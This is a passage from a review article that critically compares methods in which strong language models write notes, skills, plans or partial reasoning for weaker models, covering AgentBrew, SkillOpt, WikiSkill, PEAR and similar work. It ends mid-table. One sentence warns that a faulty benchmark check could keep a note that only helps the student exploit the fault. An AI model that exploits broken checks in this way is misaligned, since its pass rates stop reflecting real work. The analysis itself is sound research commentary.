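Developers can also test guidance on a weak model before storing it. In *AgentBrew* (Jiang and Huang, 2026), a strong model writes short notes about a weak model's mistakes. In principle, the system keeps a note only if the weak model then passes the task it had failed. These notes certainly came from a strong model, whereas it is unclear who wrote the skills that Lan and colleagues repaired.

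In Jiang and Huang's main experiments, the author model, or teacher, was DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 and the executor, or student, was Qwen3 14B.

### From a failed attempt to a stored note

The practice phase works as follows:

1. The student attempts a practice task, using any relevant notes it already has. If it passes, it moves on to the next task.
2. If it fails, the teacher reads the task and the failed attempt, then writes a note. It does not see the correct answer.
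3. The student retries the same task with the note in its prompt.
4. If the retry fails, the teacher revises the note and the student tries again, up to a fixed limit. A listing of the released software, skills.sh's *upskill*, gives the limit as three rounds.
5. If a retry passes, a curator agent merges the note with any near-duplicates and stores it, or rejects it as redundant or poor.

Unlike the strong agent in Skill Transfer, the teacher never has to solve the task itself.

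After practice, the notes no longer change and the teacher plays no further part. For each new task, the software ranks the stored notes by

score = similarity to the task × quality score × frequency penalty

The quality score reflects how well a note has worked in practice, and the penalty lowers the rank of notes that the software has selected too often. The student reads the top few notes and gets one attempt.

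### Writing for a junior reader

The teacher is instructed to write "a checklist for a junior agent, not an expert post-mortem". It must first identify the main error, such as a wrong sign or two commands in the wrong order. It must then trace the error to a specific missing skill, because "logical mistake" is too vague to act on. Finally, it must write the correction as a sequence of commands, without phrases like "deeply analyze" that the student can't turn into an action. The prompt also describes the student's known weaknesses, such as limited multi-step arithmetic.

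Jiang and Huang give an example from a problem involving the square root of 8! ÷ 70, where 8! means 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The table paraphrases the note.

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| When to use it | The student works out a full factorial before simplifying |
| Rule | Simplify the expression before calculating |
| Steps | Cancel factors shared by the top and bottom of the fraction, then calculate |
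| What to avoid | Working out the whole factorial first |
| When not to use it | The top and bottom share no factors |

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address the student's mistake. The student correctly calculated 8! as 40,320, divided by 70 to get 576, and took the square root to get 24. It then wrongly gave its results as 64 and 8. A reminder to copy the last result into the answer would have been more relevant.

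Jiang and Huang report that the student passed 55.6% of the 1,200 test tasks on which it used this note, and they take this as evidence that the note generalises. But they don't say how often the student passed the same tasks without the note, and 55.6% is well below its 76% on the whole MATH test. Those tasks may have been harder, though 1,200 is surprisingly many for a note about factorials.

### Results with Qwen3 14B

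The table compares AgentBrew with no guidance and with three other ways of using the teacher. In "Past attempts", the software stored the teacher's successful practice attempts and showed the student relevant ones. ExpeL and ACE draw written lessons from experience but don't test them on the student. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives AgentBrew's gain over no guidance in percentage points, with that gain divided by its standard error in brackets.

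| Test | Tasks | No guidance | Past attempts | ExpeL | ACE | AgentBrew | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 | +4.3 (4.9) |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 88.2 | +2.1 (1.6) |
| MBPP (short programs) | 147 | 51.0 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 61.2 | +10.2 (1.8) |
| MBPP+ (stricter checks) | 154 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 64.3 | 71.4 | +2.6 (0.5) |
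| AppWorld (using apps), normal | 168 | 22.0 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 | +9.5 (2.0) |
| AppWorld, challenge | 417 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 15.3 | +4.1 (1.7) |

Jiang and Huang list 163 MBPP tasks, but most of their percentages fit 147.

AgentBrew raised the student's score on all six tests, which is good evidence that the notes help overall, even though only the MATH gain is far beyond chance. On the normal AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek scored 41.1% without a teacher, so the notes recovered about half of the gap:

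(31.5 − 22.0) ÷ (41.1 − 22.0) = 9.5 ÷ 19.1 ≈ 0.50

The evidence that AgentBrew beats the other methods is much weaker. Jiang and Huang mark five of its six results as significantly better than the strongest rival that also gets one attempt. One of the five is a tie, with AgentBrew and the past attempts both passing 110 of the 154 MBPP+ tasks. On GSM8K, AgentBrew's 88.17% beats ExpeL's 88.10% by one problem. Its leads on AppWorld are 4 and 9 tasks, each less than one standard error. Only the MATH lead, at 1.9 standard errors, is close to the usual threshold for significance.

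The student did even better on four of the six tests when it could try each task three times. In this method, called Reflexion, the student finds out whether it passed and writes its own comments after each failure. It reached 80.1% on MATH and 93.1% on GSM8K without a teacher. Stored notes are therefore most useful when the student can't find out whether its answer is right, or when extra attempts cost too much.

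### Harm from the teacher's own attempts

The teacher's successful attempts caused the clearest harm in these results, lowering the student's GSM8K score from 86.1% to 82.6%. That is 47 more wrong answers, a drop of 2.5 standard errors. But the same attempts raised the student's other five scores, including MATH by 2.7 points. A correct example from a stronger model can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task.

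An example's usefulness probably depends on how closely it matches the new problem. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of prompts containing ten worked solutions to related problems. Compared with giving no examples, this lowered accuracy in three of five scientific domains, by as much as 11 points, but raised it by 12 points in another. When the worked solutions were for the test problem itself, accuracy was almost perfect. A model may copy the procedure it has just read even when a similar-looking problem needs a different one.

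In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed examples so that they stayed correct but looked less like the questions, for instance by adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems. The altered examples reduced accuracy most for smaller models. In some tests of whether models could tell positive sentences from negative ones, the models did worse with the altered examples than with none.

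A capable student may also have little to gain. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and MATH, giving them example answers written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. The examples seldom beat a plain instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half of their text with "XXX" usually did little harm, which suggests that the models mostly ignored the examples. Some weaker and older models benefited from ordinary worked examples, presumably because they couldn't produce the steps themselves.

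A complete record of an earlier attempt can also discourage an agent from investigating for itself. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 records of related bug fixes. The agent fixed 23 of 99 bugs with no record and between 22 and 24 with a full transcript or a prose summary, even when researchers chose the most relevant one. With the most relevant transcript, it took an average of 50 turns instead of 70 and produced more patches that couldn't be applied. Notes of about 270 tokens, divided into finding, understanding, fixing and checking the bug, worked slightly better. With these notes and a reminder when it got stuck, the agent fixed 27.6% of the bugs over three runs, compared with 24.9% without them, but the difference could be chance.

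ExpeL's lessons also lowered three of the student's six scores and ACE's notes lowered two, but none of these drops is clearly larger than chance. The largest was on MBPP+, where ACE's notes cut the score from 68.8% to 64.3%, only seven tasks, or 0.8 standard errors. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), the paper that introduced ACE, reports that it improved results with three note-writing models of very different ability. Its score fell below the unguided baseline only when the researchers deliberately kept adding harmful notes.

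### Which parts of the system matter

Jiang and Huang removed or changed one part of AgentBrew at a time and repeated the maths tests.

| Version | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| No retry test before storing notes | 75.6 | 84.6 |
| No lowering of overused or poorly matched notes | 75.0 | 84.8 |
| Strong model takes the student's place in practice | 74.9 | 85.5 |
| No notes | 71.7 | 86.1 |

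On MATH, untested notes accounted for 3.9 points of the full system's 4.3-point gain, so the retry test added almost nothing. On GSM8K, the test added 3.6 points, or 2.7 standard errors. All three altered versions scored below the unguided baseline on GSM8K, though none by a clear margin. One possible explanation is that Qwen3 14B already solved most of these problems, so there were many correct answers that unsuitable notes could make wrong.

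The most direct evidence on whether guidance has to suit its reader comes from the version in which DeepSeek, a stronger model, replaced Qwen during practice. Qwen still took the final test. It scored 85.5% on GSM8K with the resulting notes and 88.2% with notes prepared on itself, a difference of 35 problems, or about 2 standard errors. On MATH, the difference was only 1 point.

Jiang and Huang conclude that notes tailored to a strong student transfer poorly to a weak one. But replacing Qwen with DeepSeek changed two things, because DeepSeek both made the mistakes that prompted the notes and tested the notes. A strong student probably makes fewer and different mistakes, so its notes may not cover the ones Qwen makes. To separate these effects, researchers could collect Qwen's failures, have one teacher write all the notes, and then have Qwen test one copy of the notes and DeepSeek another.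 They would also need to vary the instructions to write for a junior reader, because none of these versions isolates their effect.

It is also unclear whether every note in the full system passed a retry. The practice records for MATH show 78 failed tasks. The retry procedure produced notes for 28 of them, the curator rejected 30, and the other 20 are labeled "direct-write". All the notes stored in the version with no retry test have the same label. On GSM8K, the retry procedure produced notes for 44 tasks and direct writing produced notes for 22. Jiang and Huang state that every stored note has proved effective, but they don't explain these direct writes.

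*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for testing on the student. The teacher, Qwen3.7-plus, compared its own attempts with the failures of the student, Qwen3.5 4B, and proposed changes to a skill. The software kept a change only if the student then passed the task. Across five benchmarks, the student averaged 43.5% with no skill, 59.0% with untested changes and 66.8% with tested ones. When the teacher wrote the skill from its own attempts without seeing the student's failures, the average was 58.3%, the lowest of any version with a skill.

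Most of the 7.8-point benefit from testing came from one advanced mathematics benchmark, where the score doubled from 27.4% to 54.8%. All the accepted changes for that benchmark came from practice problems that the teacher had also failed, so a teacher can write something useful to the student without being able to solve the problem.

### A student that passed its teacher by one task

Jiang and Huang also tried AgentBrew on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical tasks in areas such as system administration, security and data science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the teacher and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the student. The student practised on 25 tasks and was tested on the other 64. It passed 45.3% of those alone and 51.6% with the notes, while the teacher passed 50.0%.

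These percentages correspond to 29 tasks for the student alone, 33 for the student with the notes, and 32 for the teacher. The notes improved the student's score by four tasks, or 0.7 standard errors, putting it one task ahead of the teacher. The gap recovered is 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, but this ratio means little because the original gap was only three tasks.

Repeating the test could easily reverse the order. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores on 64 tasks would normally vary more. The teacher was also far from the best available, since Snorkel AI lists a top score of 84.7% for the full benchmark.

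The saving is also modest. The student with notes cost $0.04 per task and the teacher $0.06, but preparing the notes cost about $116. At 2 cents saved per task, an organisation would need to run 5,800 tasks to recover that cost.

### What a successful retry proves

A successful retry proves that the student can pass the task with the note in its prompt. It doesn't prove that the note made the difference, because models often give different answers to the same question. If a student has probability p of passing on each attempt and the note has no effect, the probability of at least one pass in r retries is

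1 − (1 − p)ʳ

With a 20% chance on each attempt and three retries, a useless note would survive 49% of the time.

Real agents benefit from this kind of luck. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Four more attempts without notes would therefore solve another 18.5% of tasks, or 28% of those it would fail on the first attempt.

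Jiang and Huang's own results also suggest that many of the retries in AgentBrew's practice phase might have passed without the teacher's help. With Reflexion, Qwen3 14B corrected about half of its GSM8K failures in two further attempts, using only its own comments and the knowledge that it had failed. AgentBrew's retry procedure produced notes for 44 of 87 failed GSM8K tasks, also about half, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ. The factorial note could be such a case, since a student that had already reached 24 might well have reported it correctly the next time.

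A fairer test would give the student the same number of retries without the note and keep the note only if it raised the pass rate. It would also include tasks the student already passes, because AgentBrew's retries use only failed tasks and so can't show whether a note leads the student away from a method that works. The quality scores may reveal some of these cases later, when a stored note comes up again in practice. Skill Transfer's separate validation tasks avoid part of this problem.

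The method also needs an environment that can check whether an attempt succeeded. On a maths problem, the software needs the correct answer to mark the student's attempt, and on a programming task it needs working tests. Jiang and Huang describe AgentBrew as needing no ground-truth labels, which is true only for the teacher.

Those checks can be wrong. Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 19 unreliable or badly specified tasks for version 4.0 of the benchmark, changing instructions, environments and checking programs. A faulty check could reject a useful note or keep one that only helps the student exploit the fault.

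Many jobs, such as writing a report, have no automatic check. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may have to judge the results instead, which would make testing much more expensive. With three retries for each of the 87 failed GSM8K tasks, a person would have had to mark up to 261 attempts.

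## Whether stronger models write more usable guidance

A developer who wants notes or skills for a weak model has to choose which model writes them, and the strongest models can cost 80 times as much as the cheapest. A single strong model wrote all the notes in AgentBrew's main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether a weaker author would have done as well. The direct test is to change only the author and keep the task and the model that follows the notes the same. Most experiments also change something else, such as the practice runs that the author reads, which probably explains much of the disagreement between their results.

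### Help with one question at a time

Early evidence favoured guidance written by stronger models. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested models that are now far out of date. Normally, the executor wrote its own explanation of a question and then answered it. In the test, an explanation from another model replaced the executor's own. That model was not given the executor's attempt, and its explanation did not state the answer.

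On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several background facts, Flan-T5-Large answered 58% correctly with its own explanations and 63% with those of the larger Flan-T5-XL. The larger model got steadily worse as it received more of the smaller one's explanations. The gain was bigger when the gap between the models was wider. LLaMA-65B raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B by about 8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Explanations written by people helped more than those written by models.

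This is partly a test of who knows the answer. A model that can solve more of the questions will write more correct explanations, even if it explains no more clearly. Saha and colleagues also found that correct explanations from a stronger model were not always worth giving. They had the author predict how each explanation would affect the executor and rank the questions by

expected benefit = predicted confidence in the correct answer with the explanation − predicted confidence without it

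When Flan-T5-XL explained only the top 40% of questions, the smaller model reached 71%. When it explained all of them, accuracy fell back to 63%, so the remaining explanations hurt overall. The ranking relied on knowing the correct answers, and it helped much less when the explaining model had to use its own answers instead. With this kind of selection, weaker models could also help stronger ones. Showing the explaining model examples of explanations that had corrected the smaller model's mistakes added only about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

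A later experiment comes closer to separating a model's ability to explain from its ability to solve problems. In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) let Qwen2.5 7B ask a teacher model up to five questions, and told the teacher not to reveal the answer. The main tests used 2,000 school maths problems and 100 programming problems. The researchers then varied the teacher's size from 7 to 72 billion weights. For each of the larger teachers, they chose problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually could not.

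With the 72B teacher, the share of programming problems that the student solved in at least one of several attempts rose by about 40 percentage points. With the 32B teacher, it rose by about 30. The 14B and 7B teachers made the student perform worse. The 14B teacher could solve these problems itself, so Ambati and colleagues suspect that it conveyed its reasoning poorly and led the student to try unproductive approaches.

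On maths, the teacher's size hardly mattered, and the student improved just as much when the teacher was another copy of itself. This is probably because the student had to answer directly when it worked alone, while the conversation let it reason. The maths result is therefore little evidence about whether stronger models write better guidance.

### A good solver can be a poor author

In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared skills written by four models for longer jobs with repeated parts, such as analysing the history of five code repositories. The skills in this test were small programs that chain several tool calls together. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.1 each wrote a set of skills while working on eight hard tasks, and each saw only its own runs. Each model then used all four sets without being able to change them.

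With Claude's skills, every executor completed all eight tasks and used 54 to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model that writes the skills matters more than the executor's ability, and they recommend collecting skills from highly capable models.

Their results complicate that advice, because models with higher success rates did not consistently write better skills. The table shows how many tasks each model completed without skills.

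| Model | All 126 tasks | 21 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 117 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 | 16 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91 | 12 |

MiniMax's success rate on the tasks was almost as high as Claude's, so a developer who used that rate to choose a model to write skills would have rated the two nearly equal. But MiniMax's skills saved the least. It used less than a third as many tokens as Claude when working without skills, so it may have had little repeated work to turn into a program.

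The experiment is small, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. It also avoids most of the difficulty of following instructions, since the executor only has to pick the right program and supply its inputs. Even so, the token savings differed by executor. With Gemini's skills, Claude used 69% fewer tokens and Gemini only 15% fewer.

### The author's strength and its knowledge of the executor

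The clearest comparison of author models uses SkillOpt, the method whose household skill hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance in *SkillAdam*. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop similar to *SkillAdam*'s, in which an author model edits the skill after reading the executor's practice runs. The software keeps an edit only if the executor then scores higher on separate tasks.

The researchers ran this loop with GPT-5.5 as the author, and again with the executor's own model. They also had GPT-5.5 write skills from a description of the task, without seeing any runs. The table shows these results as percentages.

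| Executor and task | No skill | GPT-5.5, description only | Executor's own model, with feedback | GPT-5.5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 36.1 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, spreadsheets | 23.5 | 33.6 | 35.4 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, search questions | 75.9 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, search questions | 55.8 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 74.8 |

With feedback, the stronger author did better in all four rows, but the weaker author still achieved 56% to 74% of the stronger author's gain. On the 280 spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.5 led the executor's own model by 1.0 standard errors for mini and 1.7 for nano, so neither lead is conclusive alone.

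Feedback seems to have mattered as much as the writer's strength. The average gain was 4.4 points when GPT-5.5 wrote from a description, 8.9 when the executor's own model wrote with feedback, and 13.4 when GPT-5.5 wrote with feedback. The feedback loop also discarded edits that failed and used far more computation, so the extra gain didn't come only from reading the executor's mistakes.

Another reason for caution about nano is that its two scores with guidance it wrote itself, 35.4% and 69.9%, are identical to those Yang and colleagues report elsewhere for nano with a rival method, Trace2Skill. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The results for mini do not have this problem, and there the weaker author's share of the gain was 56% and 62%.

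Skills written from a description alone were much less reliable. Across six other models and six kinds of task, the skills GPT-5.5 wrote this way raised 26 scores, lowered 8 and left 2 unchanged. The worst failures were on questions about Treasury bulletins, where the skill raised GPT-5.5's own score from 33.1% to 51.7% but cut GPT-5.4's from 50.0% to 20.4% and GPT-5.2's from 34.9% to 14.0%. A model's success with its own guidance is therefore a poor sign that other models can use it. On household tasks, GPT-5.5's first skill lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 73.1% to 65.7%, but the skill GPT-5.5 developed with feedback raised it to 85.8%.

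Guidance that a strong model writes without feedback usually helps somewhat. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested 22 skills that a leading model had drafted as broad reference guides to workplace tasks. The skills raised task completion by 0.9 to 5.3 points for twelve of the thirteen models that used them and lowered it by 0.3 points for the other.

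Belikova and colleagues also compared four models, including GPT-oss-120B itself, that revised skills for GPT-oss-120B after reading its runs. On spreadsheets, GPT-oss-120B scored 68.1% of the available marks with its own revision, 68.2% with Claude Opus 4.8's and 56.1% with GPT-5.5's. On presentations, its own revision led to the lowest score of the four, 79.3%, compared with 87.5% for Claude's. Each of these scores comes from only three test tasks, which is too few to rank the models that wrote the revisions. The amount of practice had a more consistent effect, as every model's skills did better after revision on five practice tasks than on one, by an average of 17 points.

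### Skills developed from the author's own runs

In other experiments, each model develops a skill for itself, and other models then use it. *WikiSkill* describes a method in which a model attempts practice tasks, records recurring problems in a set of notes and uses the notes to edit its skills. The software keeps an edit only if that same model improves. Each model therefore edited its skills using only its own failures, not those of the other models that used them.

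The researchers gave five executors the skills written by Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.6 27B. The executors were those two models, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model that wrote skills, the table gives its own score without skills and the five executors' average score with the skills it wrote.

| Task | Test size | 4B alone | 27B alone | Executors, no skill | With 4B's skills | With 27B's skills |
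|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced maths | 124 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Web search | 85 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Treasury questions | 172 | 30.2 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| Household tasks | 134 | 24.4 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 69.8 | 71.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 280 | 14.6 | 40.8 | 35.7 | 28.4 | 60.1 |

The researchers conclude that stronger source models do not necessarily produce better skills. They cite the maths results among others, but the household tasks are better evidence. The 27B model completed more than twice as many of those tasks as the 4B model, yet the two models' skills were almost equally useful to the executors. The maths results are weaker evidence because the two source models were almost equally good at maths, so one would expect them to produce similar skills.

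On spreadsheet tasks, by contrast, the 27B model's skills worked better than the 4B model's for all five executors. Even the 4B model scored 33.0% with the larger model's skills and 21.1% with its own, a difference of about 3 standard errors. The 4B model's skills hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash most, cutting its score from 50.5% to 18.1%. They contained workarounds, such as single-line Python commands, that helped a small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also called for so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of steps before it finished.

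The strongest author didn't always write the best skills. Gemini was better at spreadsheets than the 27B model when each worked alone, but its skills were less useful than the 27B model's to all four Qwen and Gemma executors. The 4B model scored 23.0% with Gemini's skills, 10 percentage points lower than with the 27B model's.

The usefulness of guidance can depend on which model's runs the writer reads, even when the writer stays the same. Belikova and colleagues developed skills from the recorded runs of different models and compared how well the skills transferred. Skills based on a single model's runs scored between 36.0% and 59.4%, while skills based on runs from a mixture of models scored 73.1%. Among the single sources, weaker models gave better results than stronger ones. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect runs are more instructive. This fits AgentBrew's result on school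 maths, where its notes worked better when the weak student had made the practice mistakes. But Belikova and colleagues don't name the executor or say how many tasks the comparison covered, and the comparison doesn't show that weaker models are better writers.

SkillOpt's transfers have the same limitation. Skills tuned on GPT-5.4's runs helped smaller GPT-5.4 models in all four tests, but the gains varied widely. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini gained 9.4 points, compared with 11.4 from a skill tuned on its own runs. GPT-5.4-nano gained only 3.0 points, compared with 19.0 from its own skill. On maths, nano did slightly better with the skill tuned on GPT-5.4's runs than with the one tuned on its own.

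### Training on a stronger model's answers

Researchers have asked a similar question about distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. In a 2025 NAACL paper, Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models on answers from twenty others and found that larger and stronger models were not always better sources. Ordinary measures of answer quality did not reliably predict which source would work best, because they did not account for how well the answers suited the learner. They therefore proposed a compatibility measure that starts from a quality score and lowers it when the learner assigns the answers a low probability, meaning it would be unlikely to write them itself.

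In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with long chains of reasoning. Models with 3 billion weights or fewer did not consistently benefit from training on them, and often learned more from shorter, simpler reasoning. A mixture of long and short examples also worked well.

The source of training examples can matter less when each example is tested on the student. Ambati and colleagues trained two small student models to ask their teacher better questions. They took candidate questions from either the student itself or a stronger model, Qwen3 30B, and favoured those that left the student most able to solve the problem. On maths, Qwen2.5 7B improved by an average of 7.0 points with its own questions and 8.5 with the stronger model's, while Mistral 7B improved by 10.1 and 10.9. The stronger model also supplied more training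 examples, so its small advantage may not be due to better questions.

These results may not carry over to written instructions. But each shows that the quality of a model's output is separate from its suitability for a weaker model, and that a strong model's output may lack either.

### Why solving and teaching come apart

A model can solve a problem with any method that works for itself, but to write a skill it must also work out which parts of the method will apply to other problems and which parts the reader would otherwise get wrong. A strong model's own runs may contain little evidence of the reader's mistakes. A weak model makes plenty of mistakes in its runs, but its fixes may help only models with the same limitations, as Gemini's results with the 4B model's spreadsheet skills show.

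A model can also describe a procedure that it cannot carry out. In *WikiSkill*, the skills that the 4B model wrote for the Treasury questions slightly lowered its own score, from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The skills described a search in several steps. *WikiSkill* reports that small models lost track of such steps in long documents and went back to their usual way of reading, while larger models followed them.

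Differences in study design help explain the conflicting results. One is how much the models writing the guidance differed in ability on the task. In the *WikiSkill* maths test, they barely differed. Another is whether the study tested the guidance on the model that would use it. SkillOpt discards edits that don't help that model, so a weak model's bad ideas do little harm. *WikiSkill* tested each skill only on the model that wrote it, so nothing stopped the 4B model's workarounds from reaching Gemini.

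The kind of task may matter too. Stronger authors had their largest advantages on programming in *Socratic Students* and on spreadsheets in *WikiSkill*, and both tasks required the executor to write code. Advice for the household game can be as simple as never putting an object back where it came from, which a small model may discover as easily as a large one. The two experiments suggest, but can't establish, that a strong author is most likely to be worth its price when the executor must write working code. For simpler procedures, a developer could first try a cheap author and test its guidance on the executor.

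## Plans and unfinished reasoning handed to a weaker model

Skills and notes describe how to do a type of task. A strong model can also do part of a particular task and leave the rest to a weaker model. It might begin the solution to a maths problem, or divide a job into steps for the weaker model to follow. The strong model then has to work on every task, so this saves money only if the weaker model does most of the work.

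### Finishing a stronger model's solution

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models could finish a solution that a stronger model had begun, an ability they call guidability. The test works as follows:

1. A model attempts each problem eight times. The researchers keep the problems that it solves once or not at all.
2. They take a correct solution from a stronger model, the guide, and cut off its reasoning after 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length.
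3. They place this text at the start of the weaker model's own reasoning, as if the weaker model had written it.
4. The weaker model continues from there and gives an answer.

The researchers tested ten freely downloadable models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on problems from a pool of 1,507 maths questions. The guides were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and QwQ 32B. No model averaged more than 9.2% on the shared set of problems that all ten had failed. On the problems it had failed individually, each model averaged between 19.7% and 35.0%. The shared set is harder because it excludes any problem that at least one of the ten could solve reliably.

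The table shows how two of the models did on their own sets as they received more of the guide's reasoning, and how often that reasoning already contained the correct answer. All figures are percentages.

| Reasoning supplied | R1-Llama 8B solved | Answer already there | R1-Qwen 1.5B solved | Answer already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 17.2 |
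| 60 | 40.0 | 27.6 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 80 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 46.2 |

With 80% of the reasoning, R1-Qwen 1.5B solved fewer problems than the supplied text had already answered, so it must have abandoned some correct answers. Li and Goyal estimate how much the models achieved themselves by subtracting the share of problems the text had already answered from the share the model solved. The difference averages 13.2 points for R1-Llama 8B and 2.8 for R1-Qwen 1.5B. This probably understates what the models achieved, because it assumes that a model succeeded whenever the text already contained the answer. R1-Llama 8B solved about a fifth of its problems after reading only the first fifth of the reasoning, although it had solved none of them more than once in eight tries on its own.

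A guide whose style was familiar from training did not clearly help. Qwen3 1.7B was trained partly on Qwen3 235B's answers, but it solved 33.4% of its problems with DeepSeek-R1 as the guide and only 25.6% with Qwen3 235B. Most models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did best with DeepSeek-R1 as the guide, but so did several models from other families. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, helped more, raising the guidability of two small models by 8 to 9 points.

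Scores on programming problems were much higher, reaching 47.3% on the shared set and 56.4% on a model's own set. To find out how much the models were adding, Li and Goyal ended the reasoning right after the supplied text and forced an answer. DeepMath 1.5B still solved 35.9% of its problems, compared with 36.2% when it could continue reasoning, so the supplied text evidently accounted for most of its score. But continuing to reason added between 7 and 14 points for four of the seven models in the coding test.

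### What the test leaves out

The test selects problems that the executor cannot solve alone, which partly explains the low scores. As a check, Li and Goyal supplied partial reasoning on problems that each model had solved in all eight attempts. Every model scored at least 98%, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not make an executor fail when it continues another model's text. But this check cannot show whether the partial reasoning helps, because the models could already solve these problems.

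Neither set includes problems that a model solves in two to seven of eight attempts. Guidance could make the model more reliable on such problems, and an organisation is more likely to give a cheap model this kind of work than work it nearly always fails. The low guidability scores therefore don't show that unfinished reasoning is useless on easier problems.

Unfinished reasoning can also do harm if it goes in the wrong direction. In a companion test, the researchers interrupted models with reasoning about a different problem. The average success rate fell to 74.9% on questions that all fifteen models normally solved every time. Qwen3 1.7B still solved 98.4%, while AM-Thinking 32B, the best of the fifteen at maths, solved 33.4%. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from misdirected reasoning.

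### Strong planners and weak executors

A plan can divide a hard job into smaller ones, whereas unfinished reasoning leaves the executor with the rest of the same problem. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the planner and the executor each matter. The planner writes the steps and the executor uses the tools. The planner can then read the results and revise the plan. The benchmark is mainly about security, but it also records ordinary performance on 84 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

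The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for the three pairs of models that the researchers tried in every combination.

| Stronger / weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Stronger plans, weaker executes | Weaker plans, stronger executes | Weaker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5-nano | 70.2 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
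| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 76.2 |

A weak planner lowered the GPT pair's score by 21.5 points, while a weak executor did not lower it. For the Gemini pair, a weak planner lowered the score by 30.6 points and a weak executor by 23.5, so both roles mattered. The DeepSeek models were too close in ability for it to matter much which model took which role.

Weak executors did much better with plans from stronger models than with their own. GPT-5-nano completed 57.7% of tasks with its own plans and 72.3% with GPT-5's, slightly more than GPT-5 completed when it both planned and executed. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 29.6% with its own plans to 48.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, closing 55% of the gap between the two models. These results don't compare having a plan with having none.

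Part of the planner's value came from seeing what had happened so far. In a separate test with more rounds of planning, GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano completed about 87% of tasks when both kept a record of earlier steps, and 75% when neither did. When only the planner kept a record, they completed 86%. A plan written once and never revised may therefore be less useful than these results suggest.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

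Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and added up the costs in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*. On competition maths problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the plans and the much cheaper Qwen3.5 27B carried them out using Python. The pair answered 80.6% correctly at about 11 cents a problem, while Opus in both roles answered 80.2% correctly at $1.28 a problem. The choice of planner made a difference, since Qwen scored 70.0% with plans from GLM 5.1 and 65.0% with plans from MiniMax M2.7.

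The saving is large because execution uses far more text than planning. On one set of finance questions, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per question, while the executor read about 239,000, mostly because it reread earlier tool results at every step.

The researchers also tried small and large models from the same family in every combination. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

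| Task | Models | Small in both roles | Large plans, small executes | Small plans, large executes | Large in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
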